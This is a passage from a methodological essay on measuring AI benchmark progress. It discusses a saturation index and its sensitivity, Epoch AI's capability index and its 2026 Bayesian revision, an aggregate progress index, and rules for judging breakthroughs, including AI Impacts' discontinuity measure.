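$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{s_1-s_k}{SE_\Delta}, \qquad S=e^{-R_{\text{norm}}^2}.$$

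The index is 1 when the best and fifth-best systems tie, 0.37 when they are one standard error apart, and about 0.02 when they are two standard errors apart. An index of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation, and at least 0.9 as very high.

Akhtar and colleagues applied this index to 60 text benchmarks. They took most of them from 61 technical documents by major AI developers, choosing only benchmarks that appeared in at least five of the documents. They found the rest in widely cited papers and through targeted searches. The index was high or very high for 29 of the 60, so they concluded that nearly half of the benchmarks were saturated.

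### How much the index depends on its settings

The index is sensitive to the number of systems included. In the invented history, the five best scores are 93.4, 93.2, 93.0, 90.0 and 80.6. The gap from first to fifth is 12.8 points, with a standard error of 8.3 points, which gives a low index of 0.09. The index rises to 0.79 with only the top four systems and to 0.996 with only the top three, where the gap is 0.4 points.

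The problem is the fifth score, which belongs to E. E was two and a half years old when paper J appeared, so its weakness is not evidence that the test can still separate current systems. Akhtar and colleagues chose five scores because most of their benchmarks had results for about five to seven recent, capable models, and they warn that a larger number would mix in older ones. Using five scores already does this on a benchmark with few recent results.

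Their choice of effective test size has an even larger effect. For a test of $n$ independent questions, the usual formula divides by $n$. They divide by $\sqrt{n}$ instead, which treats the 1,000 questions of the invented benchmark as only 32. The standard error of I's score rises from 0.8 points to 4.4, and halving it would take 16 times as many questions instead of four.

They give a practical reason. Their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the usual formula would have given the largest tests tiny standard errors and so very low saturation. There is also some reason to allow for extra error, because differences in prompts and settings can move a score by several points. But a longer test doesn't reduce this error, so it doesn't justify the square root in particular.

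The table gives the index for the invented history at each of the three effective sizes that Akhtar and colleagues tried on their own data.

| Effective size | Top three systems | Top four | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| $\sqrt{1000}\approx 32$ | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The same five scores can therefore indicate very high, low or very low saturation. The square root also affects which scores count as statistically similar, which Akhtar and colleagues define as less than 1.96 standard errors apart. It enlarges the standard errors so much that E's 80.6% and I's 93.4% are only 1.5 standard errors apart and count as similar, even though they are almost nine apart with the usual formula.

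The cut-off of 0.7 roughly and partly makes up for this, because the gap must be below 0.6 standard errors for the index to reach 0.7. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. With the usual standard error, the index would fall to 0.14, in the "low" category, even though the best and fifth-best models would still be statistically similar by the 1.96 rule. Fixing the index would therefore mean changing the cut-offs as well as replacing the square root.

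The study's sensitivity check supports the same conclusion. When Akhtar and colleagues used three systems instead of five, 48.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five possible categories. Only 23.3% did with an effective size of 1, and 18.3% (11 of 60) with the full test size. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92, and most benchmarks that changed category moved to a neighbouring one.

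The ranking of benchmarks from most to least saturated is therefore fairly trustworthy, but the figure of nearly half is not. A larger effective size makes every standard error smaller, which can only lower the index, so with the usual formula and the same cut-offs the total could not be more than 29.

### What went with saturation

Akhtar and colleagues also tested several common beliefs about what keeps a benchmark useful. Twenty-three researchers recorded properties of the 60 benchmarks, such as their age, their languages and whether the test questions were public. In a regression that included these properties, age and test size were most consistently associated with saturation.

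The evidence that older benchmarks are more likely to be saturated is weak. Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years, and the trend was not statistically significant by itself. If these figures are right, a large share of benchmarks can no longer separate the top models within two years of release, and that share grows only modestly over the next few years.

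The finding on test size partly follows from how the index is defined. A larger $n$ gives a smaller standard error, which lowers the index for the same set of scores. Larger tests do measure small differences more precisely, so the advice to build them is sound. But the regression would have found some association even if the scores on large and small tests had been equally close together.

Some popular safeguards made no clear difference. Benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as public ones, though only four of the 60 were private, far too few to rule out a benefit. There was also no meaningful difference between the 28 benchmarks with multiple-choice or similar closed formats and the 31 with open-ended answers, a better-balanced comparison. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average, which may explain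 the difference. Tests written by experts seemed to last longer than others of a similar age. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language tasks, were still unsaturated after years of use.

Benchmarks with more citations were more saturated, but the association was no longer significant after allowing for the benchmarks' age. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that years of repeated tuning against a fixed test gradually push the top scores together. That is plausible, but they compared different benchmarks at only one point in time, so they can't show that tuning was the cause.

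### Telling a ceiling from a pause

A more basic limitation is that the index doesn't test the second condition in the definition of saturation. Akhtar and colleagues estimate the ceiling as the best score so far, so the top system is always at the ceiling, whatever its score. The index only measures how close the other systems' scores are to the top one.

In September 2019, the invented history had three results, 63.5%, 62.0% and 61.0%, which give a very high index of 0.96. Six months later, D raised the record by 16.5 points. The index could not have shown that the benchmark was stagnant rather than saturated, but knowing that the ceiling was about 97% would have been enough to tell.

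Real benchmarks show the same pattern. LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions so that models can't memorise them, has an index of 0.99, the highest of the study's worked examples, even though its top scores were only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that the models have stagnated rather than completed the task, which seems right unless LiveBench has unusually many faulty questions.

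A low plateau might also be a real ceiling. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that some tasks have a ceiling below 100% because the prompt doesn't contain enough information to determine a right answer. For an input $X$ and a target output $Y$, the "reliability ceiling" is

$$R^*=\frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}.$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the target before seeing the input, and $I(X;Y)$ is how much of that uncertainty the input removes. In arithmetic, the input determines the answer, so the ceiling is 1. In creative writing, the ceiling is lower because the target depends heavily on a reader's tastes, which the input doesn't reveal. Larger models can't exceed this ceiling, because processing can't add information that the input lacks.

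As evidence for the theory, Majumdar applied the saturation index to benchmarks for code, mathematics, question answering and writing. All the highly saturated mathematics benchmarks had nearly perfect top scores. Of the writing benchmarks, all but one were highly saturated, and most had top scores well below the maximum. The theory predicts this pattern, but stagnation would produce it too, and the index can't distinguish between the two. The formula also doesn't give a ceiling in benchmark points, so it can't be used to show that the highest achievable score on a particular writing test is, say, 80%.

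The theory shows that a ceiling can move. If the missing information exists somewhere, a system that can search for documents or ask the user a question has a higher ceiling than one that sees only the prompt. A record curve that flattened for models without search might rise again once testers allow search, and the jump would be due as much to the higher ceiling as to the new model.

The most direct way to find a benchmark's ceiling is to examine the questions that the best systems keep getting wrong. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, which found that many of the tasks models often failed had automatic checks that rejected working solutions. Counting these faulty tasks would give a better estimate of the ceiling than any formula based on the top five scores.

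## Placing many benchmarks on one scale

When a benchmark saturates, researchers move to a harder one, and a new record curve starts near the bottom. Neither curve shows how far the newest models are ahead of those from a few years ago. The old models would mostly have failed the new test, and few people run new models on the old one. Converting scores to log-odds doesn't solve this by itself, because we still need to estimate how much harder the second test is.

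*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind published in December 2025, estimates one capability number for each model and one difficulty number for each benchmark, all on the same scale. Epoch AI maintains an up-to-date Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) that is based on this method.

### From capability to score

The method assumes that a model's score rises roughly in a straight line with its capability, except that it stays at 0% when the test is far too hard and at 100% when it is far too easy. Real scores don't turn such sharp corners, so Ho and colleagues use a smooth S-shaped curve, the sigmoid:

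$$\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The predicted score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope controls how quickly the score changes around that point, and it is steep when most of the questions are about equally hard.

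Suppose two benchmarks have a slope of 1 and difficulties of 0 and 3. A model that scores 80% on the easier one has a capability of 1.39, because $\sigma(1.39)=0.80$. On the harder one it should score $\sigma(1.39-3)$, or about 17%. One more unit of capability raises these scores to about 92% and 35%, so the same improvement adds 12 points on the easier benchmark and 18 on the harder one.

With a single benchmark there is nothing to compare difficulties with, so we can set $D_b=0$ and $\alpha_b=1$. Solving the equation for capability then gives

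$$C_m=\ln\frac{s}{1-s},$$

where $s$ is the score as a fraction. These are the log-odds from the previous section, so in the invented history D's jump is still 0.83 and G's is still 0.77.

The scale is more useful when there is a second benchmark. On a test with difficulty 3 and slope 1, the formula predicts that the systems from papers C, D, E and G would score about 8%, 17%, 17% and 31%. D's gain over C would be 8.6 points and G's gain over E would be 13.8, whereas on the original test D gained 16.5 points and G gained 9.4. The raw scores from the two tests would therefore rank papers D and G in opposite orders. On the capability scale, D's gain is 0.83 and G's is 0.77 whichever test is used, provided that the sigmoid is the right curve.

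A benchmark's slope also affects how much improvement a real jump in score represents. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 index points. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and about 35 more on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. The same jump in score therefore represents little more than a third as much improvement on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML.

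### How overlap links old models to new ones

The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A full table would have 6,802 scores, so about four fifths were missing. The method can still compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

Suppose an old model took only the easier benchmark above and scored 62%, and a new model took only the harder one and scored 80%. A third model took both, scoring 92% on the easier benchmark and 35% on the harder one. Its log-odds are about 3 lower on the harder benchmark, so that benchmark must be about 3 units harder. The old model's capability is then 0.49 and the new model's is 1.39 + 3 = 4.39, a difference of 3.9 units.

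One connecting model is enough here only because we already know both slopes. Normally the harder test's slope and difficulty are both unknown, so at least two models must have taken both tests, and more are needed to average out the noise. This is why Ho and colleagues dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

A computer can estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together in a few seconds. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

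The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves them unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The paper puts the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so one unit on the paper's scale equals very roughly 24 index points.

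In the paper, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. On the index, Epoch AI finds a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174. That score puts it further ahead of GPT-5 than GPT-5 was of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

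Past values on a record curve drawn from the index can change, unlike those on an ordinary record curve. Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, so new data can slightly change an old model's value even if nobody has retested it. This can change the size of a past jump and, if two models were close, which of them held the record.

### Does the scale predict anything?

The simplest check is to compare the predicted scores with the real ones. $R^2$, the share of the variation in the scores that the predictions account for, averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. That is good for a method that gives each model a single number, but the test was not very demanding because the method had been fitted to the same scores.

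A better check uses outside data. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of METR's models to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, then tested the line on the rest. The $R^2$ was 0.85. Scores on GPQA Diamond alone gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified or LiveBench were worse than guessing the average. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but from only about ten models.

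The combined scale therefore predicts time horizons better than a typical single benchmark does. But capability and time horizon have both risen steeply with release date, and any two quantities that do so will correlate well. A more convincing test would compare models released at about the same time. The check may also be hard to repeat on the newest models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

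The fitted line converts a capability $C$ into a time horizon $h$, in minutes:

$$h=e^{3.69C-4.58}.$$

The table applies this and the WinoGrande curve to some of the paper's capability estimates.

| Model | Capability | Predicted WinoGrande score | Predicted time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 1.40 | 80% | 2 minutes |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83% | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 86% | 8 minutes |
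| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 89% | 23 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 3 hours |

From Claude 2.0 to GPT-5, the predicted WinoGrande score rises by 13 points, while the predicted time horizon grows about a hundredfold. Both columns come from the same capability numbers, so they rank the models in the same order and differ only in how large the progress looks.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* takes this as a basic problem with such scales. It compares the index to IQ, where the size of the intervals also comes from modelling assumptions. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. But this follows from the choice of formula, and the scores can't confirm it. When the slope is 1, the predicted odds of a right answer are

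$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\frac{e^{C}}{e^{D}},$$

so we could just as well call $e^C$ the capability and $e^D$ the difficulty. Every prediction would stay the same. But in the invented history D's jump would now be 2.3 and G's 4.9, which makes G the much bigger improvement. The objection seems right. The scale is good evidence about the order of models, and weaker evidence about whether one jump was larger than another at a different level.

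### One number for many skills

A single capability number can't accurately describe a model's ability at every skill. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues regard these patterns as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on coding and Google DeepMind on images. They also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, which found two main dimensions. One was close to general capability, and the other, which Burnham called "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

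The choice of benchmarks in an index can affect which model holds the record. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave it 166 on the general index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra also set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's separate mathematics index, but it scored 164 on the software index, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Its release would therefore appear as a new record in a history of general capability but not in a history of software skill.

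Another response is to estimate several numbers for each model. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) scores models separately on fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out tasks over many steps) and older question-answering tests. It also places groups of people on the same axes. By its estimates, models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge by the summer of 2026, but human experts still led on fluid intelligence. The extra detail makes the results less stable. Four of the ten runs settled on a different solution, which moved the forecast dates for overtaking the human groups by months to years.

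Ho and colleagues used one number mainly for simplicity, since few people had tried to combine benchmarks in this way. They defend this choice by pointing out that one number predicts most scores well. That defence is reasonable for tracking general-purpose models over several years, but much weaker for judging a single paper that improved one skill.

### Problems with the benchmarks themselves

New benchmarks probably look harder than they are. When every model scores close to zero, all the data sit on the flat part of the curve, where a small change in score means a large change in estimated difficulty. With a slope of 1, a score of 1% puts a model 4.6 units below the benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 2% puts it 3.9 units below. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are somewhat too high for this reason, and they show wide error bars around them.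 The estimates should improve once some models reach the middle of the curve.

The results also depend on how people group questions into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make its questions count about twice as much, with no change in the data. Using results for individual questions would avoid this. That approach, item response theory, comes from educational testing and is the source of the sigmoid formula. Ho and colleagues used whole-benchmark scores because they wanted to cover a wide range of difficulty, and many benchmarks have no published results more detailed than that.

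Differences in test settings can affect the whole scale. Suppose the connecting model in the earlier example had scored 45% on the harder test instead of 35%, because its testers used more helpful prompts. The harder test would seem only 2.6 units harder than the easier one, and every model tested only on the harder one would be placed 0.4 units lower. Epoch AI's own test runs limit this problem, but the 2025 paper also used many outside scores. When it had several results for a model under different settings, it used the highest, which favours models that people have tested more often.

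Companies may also publish only their most flattering results, or tune their models to well-known tests. Epoch AI says that its own tests and independent leaderboards reduce the problem of selective publication, because they report scores whatever the outcome. It acknowledges that tuning is a problem, and sees some evidence that developers of downloadable models do it more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models are behind private ones.

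Finally, the basic formula assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%, but a test's real range may be narrower. On the invented benchmark, with its floor of 25% and ceiling of 97%, the formula would place a useless system only 1.1 units below the test's difficulty and a perfect one only 3.5 units above it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Using many benchmarks helps, since harder tests can place the strong models on the scale and easier ones the weak models. Epoch AI now also normalises scores, which presumably corrects for guessing, but errors in the answer keys are harder to correct for.

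### The revision of November 2026

In November 2026, Epoch AI kept the sigmoid formula but changed how it estimates the formula's parameters. Álvarez and Barry (2026) say in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

The 2025 paper looked for the single best value of each number. To draw an error bar, Ho and colleagues moved one estimate until the total error of the fit rose by 5%, a threshold with no obvious statistical meaning. The Bayesian version produces thousands of complete sets of values, each plausible given the scores. A model's published index value is its average over these sets, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Because every set includes all the models, the share of sets in which one model scores higher than another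 gives the probability that it is better, and the probability that a new model has set a record can be calculated the same way.

The revision also treats noise differently. The old method gave a two-point error the same weight everywhere on the curve. The new one assumes that scores vary less near the ends, with a standard deviation of

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted score as a fraction and $\sigma_b$ is the benchmark's noise at a predicted score of 50%. If $\sigma_b$ is ten percentage points, the standard deviation falls to 4.4 points at a predicted score of 95% and to 2.0 points at 99%. Each benchmark has its own $\sigma_b$, so a test with erratic results has less influence.

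Scores near the top still measure capability imprecisely. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the index and the private problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A score of 50% puts a model at 161.6 index points, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% puts it at 176, give or take 4. The uncertainty is about five times as large at 95% because the curve relating scores to index points is about a fifth as steep there. If noise shrinks near the top, as the revised index assumes, the uncertainty would be only 2.3 times as large. Because of this imprecision, Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

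Perfect scores cause a further difficulty. The new method describes the noise with a beta distribution, which can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI changes a score of 100% to 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this choice. This is probably because the beta distribution depends on the logarithm of the distance from a perfect score. Replacing 99.9% with 99.99% changes that logarithm by 2.3, although both figures stand for the same perfect result. The strongest models are the most likely to have perfect scores, so the choice could affect the records.

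Low ceilings may also matter more than before. If a strong model scores 97% on a test where 97% is the highest achievable score, the new method may treat the missing three points as evidence that the model is weaker, because it assumes little noise near the top. The revision also doesn't address the splitting problem, since it still uses one score per benchmark.

Under the new method, Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in every set of values, so these two anchor models have no uncertainty. The intervals for other models therefore show how uncertain their positions are relative to the anchors.

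### An index that counts new benchmarks as progress

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) aims to measure the growth of the whole field. Individual benchmarks have a maximum score and go out of use, so the paper combines many of them into an Aggregate State of the Art index, which can keep rising indefinitely. The index serves as the measure of output in the paper's study of how researchers and computing power produce progress.

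The index covers 8,858 pairs of a task and a dataset, such as machine translation on a particular English–German dataset. It rises when a new pair appears or when a system sets a new record on an existing one. Records count for more on pairs with more published results. Douglas and Verstyuk set the index to 1 in 2009, calculate it daily, and find that it doubles about every two and a half to three years.

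Douglas and Verstyuk compare their method to stock market indices such as the Dow Jones and the S&P 500. The managers of those indices adjust the calculation when a new company joins, so that its arrival alone doesn't change the total, whereas Douglas and Verstyuk deliberately count a new benchmark as growth. One argument for this is that people often create a benchmark when a task first becomes feasible, and a field that can attempt more tasks has progressed in some sense. But people also create benchmarks because there are more researchers, or because a new dataset is an easy way to publish a paper.

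The count also depends on how finely someone divides the tasks. Each Atari video game is a separate pair, so a paper that tests one method on dozens of games can set dozens of records at once. One increase labeled on Douglas and Verstyuk's chart involved improvements on 43 pairs. The capability model has a similar splitting problem, but here finer division adds to measured growth as well as changing the weights.

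The two approaches can easily give different measures of speed. Suppose researchers had published ten new benchmarks in June 2022, and paper I's system, which had raised the record on the invented benchmark by only 0.4 points, had the first result on each. The aggregate index would go up because there were ten more benchmarks. The capability model would use the new scores mostly to estimate how hard the ten tests were, and its estimate of the system's capability would change only if the scores gave new information about it. If one general-purpose model instead made a large advance on a few very hard tests, the capability scale would rise sharply, while the aggregate index might barely move because it includes thousands of other pairs.

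Their units differ too. The aggregate index can double, but doubling has no meaning on the capability scale because its zero is arbitrary. Capability can be converted into a quantity that can double, but the doubling time then depends on the conversion. At 0.55 units a year, the odds of a right answer on WinoGrande double about every 15 months, while the predicted time horizon doubles about every four months. Neither figure contradicts Douglas and Verstyuk's two and a half to three years, because each describes the growth of a different quantity.

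They also cover different periods. Douglas and Verstyuk compare their index with their model of research using 14 yearly values starting in 2009, so the comparison ends around 2022. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports faster growth starting in April 2024, which is too late for the comparison to include.

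## Rules for calling a result a breakthrough

Calling a jump in points, log-odds or index units a breakthrough requires choosing a cut-off and deciding whether to compare the jump with earlier progress. The table applies six possible rules to the invented history. It leaves out paper A, the first result.

| Rule | Results that pass |
|---|---|
| Beats every earlier score | C, D, E, G, H, I |
| Raises the record by at least 5 points | D, G |
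| Removes a larger share of the remaining errors than any earlier record | C, D, G |
| Arrives at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend | none |
| Begins a lasting period in which the record rises at least twice as fast | D |
| Is the first to match a group of people who score 90% | G |

D and G each pass four of the six rules, though not the same four. The cut-offs of five points and a doubling of speed are arbitrary, and other values would change the lists.

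### New records and large jumps

If every record counts as a breakthrough, breakthroughs are very frequent. Epoch AI lists 13 successive records that reasoning models set on its capabilities index between September 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven or eight weeks. Some of these gains were small, such as GPT-5 Pro's 0.3-point gain over GPT-5, which scored 150. GPT-5 Pro's 90% interval ran from 148.9 to 152.5, so it may not have been better than GPT-5. The count also depends on how companies schedule their releases. A company that improves its model by six points in a year sets one record if it releases only the final version, and three if it also releases two versions along the way.

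Requiring a minimum gain excludes trivial records. With a minimum of five points, D and G pass, and with ten, only D does. But any fixed minimum becomes harder to meet as the record nears the ceiling. After H, the record was 93% and the ceiling was 97%, so no later paper could have passed the five-point rule, however good its method. The rule also ignores time, so a five-point jump counts the same after one month without a record as after five years.

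A large, fast rise isn't always good news. The European Commission's article warns that very quick progress on a benchmark may be a sign of overfitting, where researchers have tuned their systems to the test in ways that may not help with real problems.

The share of remaining errors removed works better near the ceiling. H gained only three points, but it removed 30% of the errors that were left. One way to turn this measure into a rule is to count any record that removes a larger share than all the records before it. Nobody then has to pick a cut-off, but the first jump always passes, which is why C is on the list with just 4%. Passing also gets harder with every new record. If six jumps came in random order, the chance that the $k$-th was the largest so far would be $1/k$, and the expected number of breakthroughs would be

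$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\tfrac15+\tfrac16=2.45.$$

Under the rule, the invented history has three breakthroughs, about as many as it would have if the jumps were in random order. A fixed cut-off of 40% seems more sensible, and only D and G would pass it.

### Years of progress at the earlier rate

None of these rules takes account of how fast the record was already rising. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, needed a rule that did. It was searching the history of technology for sudden jumps, in everything from bridges to explosives, to help judge whether AI was likely to make one. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years early it arrived:

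$$\text{years ahead}=\frac{\text{jump}}{\text{earlier rate per year}}-\text{years since the previous point}.$$

The earlier rate of progress is the average yearly rise between the start of the trend and the last point before the jump. In AI Impacts' example, the best figure was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new development has now raised it to 800. That 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the development is 95 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts calls a lead of at least ten years a substantial discontinuity and a lead of at least 100 years a large one.

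Because the formula subtracts the time that has passed, catching up doesn't count. If a field makes no progress for a century and then makes all of that century's expected progress at once, it is zero years ahead.

This rule requires at least two earlier data points, and Paper D has just enough. From A to C, the record rose by 1.5 points in eight months, or 2.25 points a year. At that rate, D's 16.5-point gain would have taken 7.3 years. It took half a year, so D was 6.8 years ahead of the trend. For G, the earlier trend runs from A to E and includes D's jump, so the rate is 13.1 points a year. At that rate, G's 9.4-point gain would have taken 0.7 years, but it took a full year. G was therefore slightly behind the trend, although it removed a larger share of the remaining errors than any record before it.

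D's figure is sensitive to small changes in earlier scores because its earlier rate comes from only two results. If C had answered ten fewer questions correctly, that rate would have been 0.75 points a year, and D would have been almost 23 years ahead. With ten more correct answers for C, D would have been 3.6 years ahead. A change of one percentage point in another paper's result could therefore decide whether D counts as a breakthrough.

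Whether a result counts as a breakthrough can also depend on the unit used to measure progress. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* applies the rule to one of the best-known results in deep learning. In the ImageNet competitions of 2010 and 2011, every team mislabelled at least 25% of the images. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet mislabelled only 16.4%. AI Impacts doubted that error rates fall in a straight line, since going from 50% to 49% is probably easier than going from 2% to 1%. It therefore repeated the calculation with the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error rate. The table gives the same calculations for AlexNet, D and G.

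| Result | Years ahead, by error rate | By logarithm of error rate | By reciprocal of error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 6.8 | 9.5 | 13.4 |
| G | −0.3 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

AlexNet falls short of the ten-year threshold on every scale, while D passes it on one. Only two earlier competitions provide data on the trend before AlexNet, so that trend could have had almost any shape, as AI Impacts acknowledges. But if AlexNet was a breakthrough in any ordinary sense, a ten-year threshold is too high for benchmarks.

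The threshold suits technologies with decades or centuries of data, but many AI benchmarks stop being useful after a few years. When scores rise quickly, a ten-year lead can be impossible. After E, the invented record was 16.4 points below the ceiling and had been rising by 13.1 points a year, so even a system that reached the ceiling would have gained only about 1.2 years of progress. When progress is measured in percentage points, a result can pass the threshold only if earlier progress was very slow.

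AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from a Swedish association that plays chess programs against each other, and finds no jump between 1984 and 2018 that put ratings ten or more years ahead of the trend. The most notable jump, in 2008, put them four years ahead. A new program, Deep Rybka 3, took first place on the list then, but the association also moved some programs to faster computers. The average program on the list gained 120 rating points, so some of the jump probably came from the hardware. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* dates what looks like the same jump to 2007 and puts it at a little over five years, so even one organisation can get different answers from similar data.

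Large jumps seem to be uncommon in technology generally. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, including the two in AI. Twenty of them had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of at least 100 years. However, many of these jumps followed sparse or erratic data, so any line through the earlier points was partly a guess. Only ten events produced a jump of at least 100 years that a researcher also judged a clear departure from an established trend. Such jumps are probably even rarer in technology as a whole, because AI Impacts chose trends it expected to contain jumps.

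The choice of curve can matter as much as the data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the earlier trend in ship size if that trend was exponential. If the trend was hyperbolic, which steepens even faster, the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead, depending on the measure of size. AI Impacts normally chooses between a straight line and an exponential curve by judgement, so two careful researchers could disagree about such a case.

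### Shapes of record curves

Researchers can also look at the shape of the whole record curve instead of judging one jump. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 curves by shape using a self-organising map, a type of neural network that groups similar curves together. They included only curves with at least five entries over at least a year. Of these, 43% showed steady growth, 35% an early plateau and 22% (241 curves) a late burst. With this method, nobody has to decide in advance how large a burst must be.

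The sorting doesn't justify treating the 241 curves as a count of late breakthroughs, because the algorithm had to put every curve into one of three groups, even if it fitted none of them well. It would still produce three groups if real record curves varied smoothly from very early to very late rises, with no distinct types. The counts alone therefore can't establish that late bursts are a separate kind of event, or that they happen more often than they would if jumps came at random times.

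Benchmarks with several metrics also count more than once, so one good paper on a benchmark with three metrics could add three curves to the burst group.

The shape of a curve can change as new results arrive. To find clear examples, Ott and colleagues compared the real curves with three ideal ones: a straight line, a curve that rises steeply and then flattens ($-1/x$ for $x$ from 1 to 50), and one that stays flat and then rises steeply ($-1/x$ for $x$ from −50 to −1). In March 2020, the invented record curve was closest to the third shape, because it had risen by 1.5 points in eight months and then by 16.5 in six. With only three records, though, it was too short for the study. By June 2022, the same curve was closest to the straight line, even though D and G accounted for most of the rise.

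"Steady growth" therefore doesn't rule out large jumps. Ott and colleagues give ImageNet as their example of continuous growth, and ImageNet is the benchmark on which AlexNet became famous. Curve shapes are reasonable for describing thousands of benchmarks at once, but they are a poor way to decide whether a particular paper was a breakthrough.

### Testing for a change of speed

A jump and a trend break can happen together. AI Impacts found that a new material in 1987 raised the highest known superconducting temperature by the equivalent of 140 years of earlier progress, and that the yearly rise in the record went from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin. But a trend break can also begin with a modest jump. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 136.6 on Epoch AI's index in September 2024, when the record was 130.0. The record had been rising by about three points a year, so o1-mini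 was roughly two years ahead, far short of ten years. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the record for reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, compared with six for other models.

Trend breaks are arguably more important than jumps, because a faster rate of improvement eventually adds more than any single result. But nobody can identify a trend break on the day it starts. In the invented history, the record's rate of improvement more than doubled, from 2.25 points a year before D to about 6.0 points a year from D to I. This wasn't visible in June 2020, when E had added 0.6 points in three months, or 2.4 points a year, almost the same rate as before D. Most of the later speed-up came from G's jump of 9.4 points, so although the trend-break rule dates the start of the change to D, D didn't necessarily cause it.

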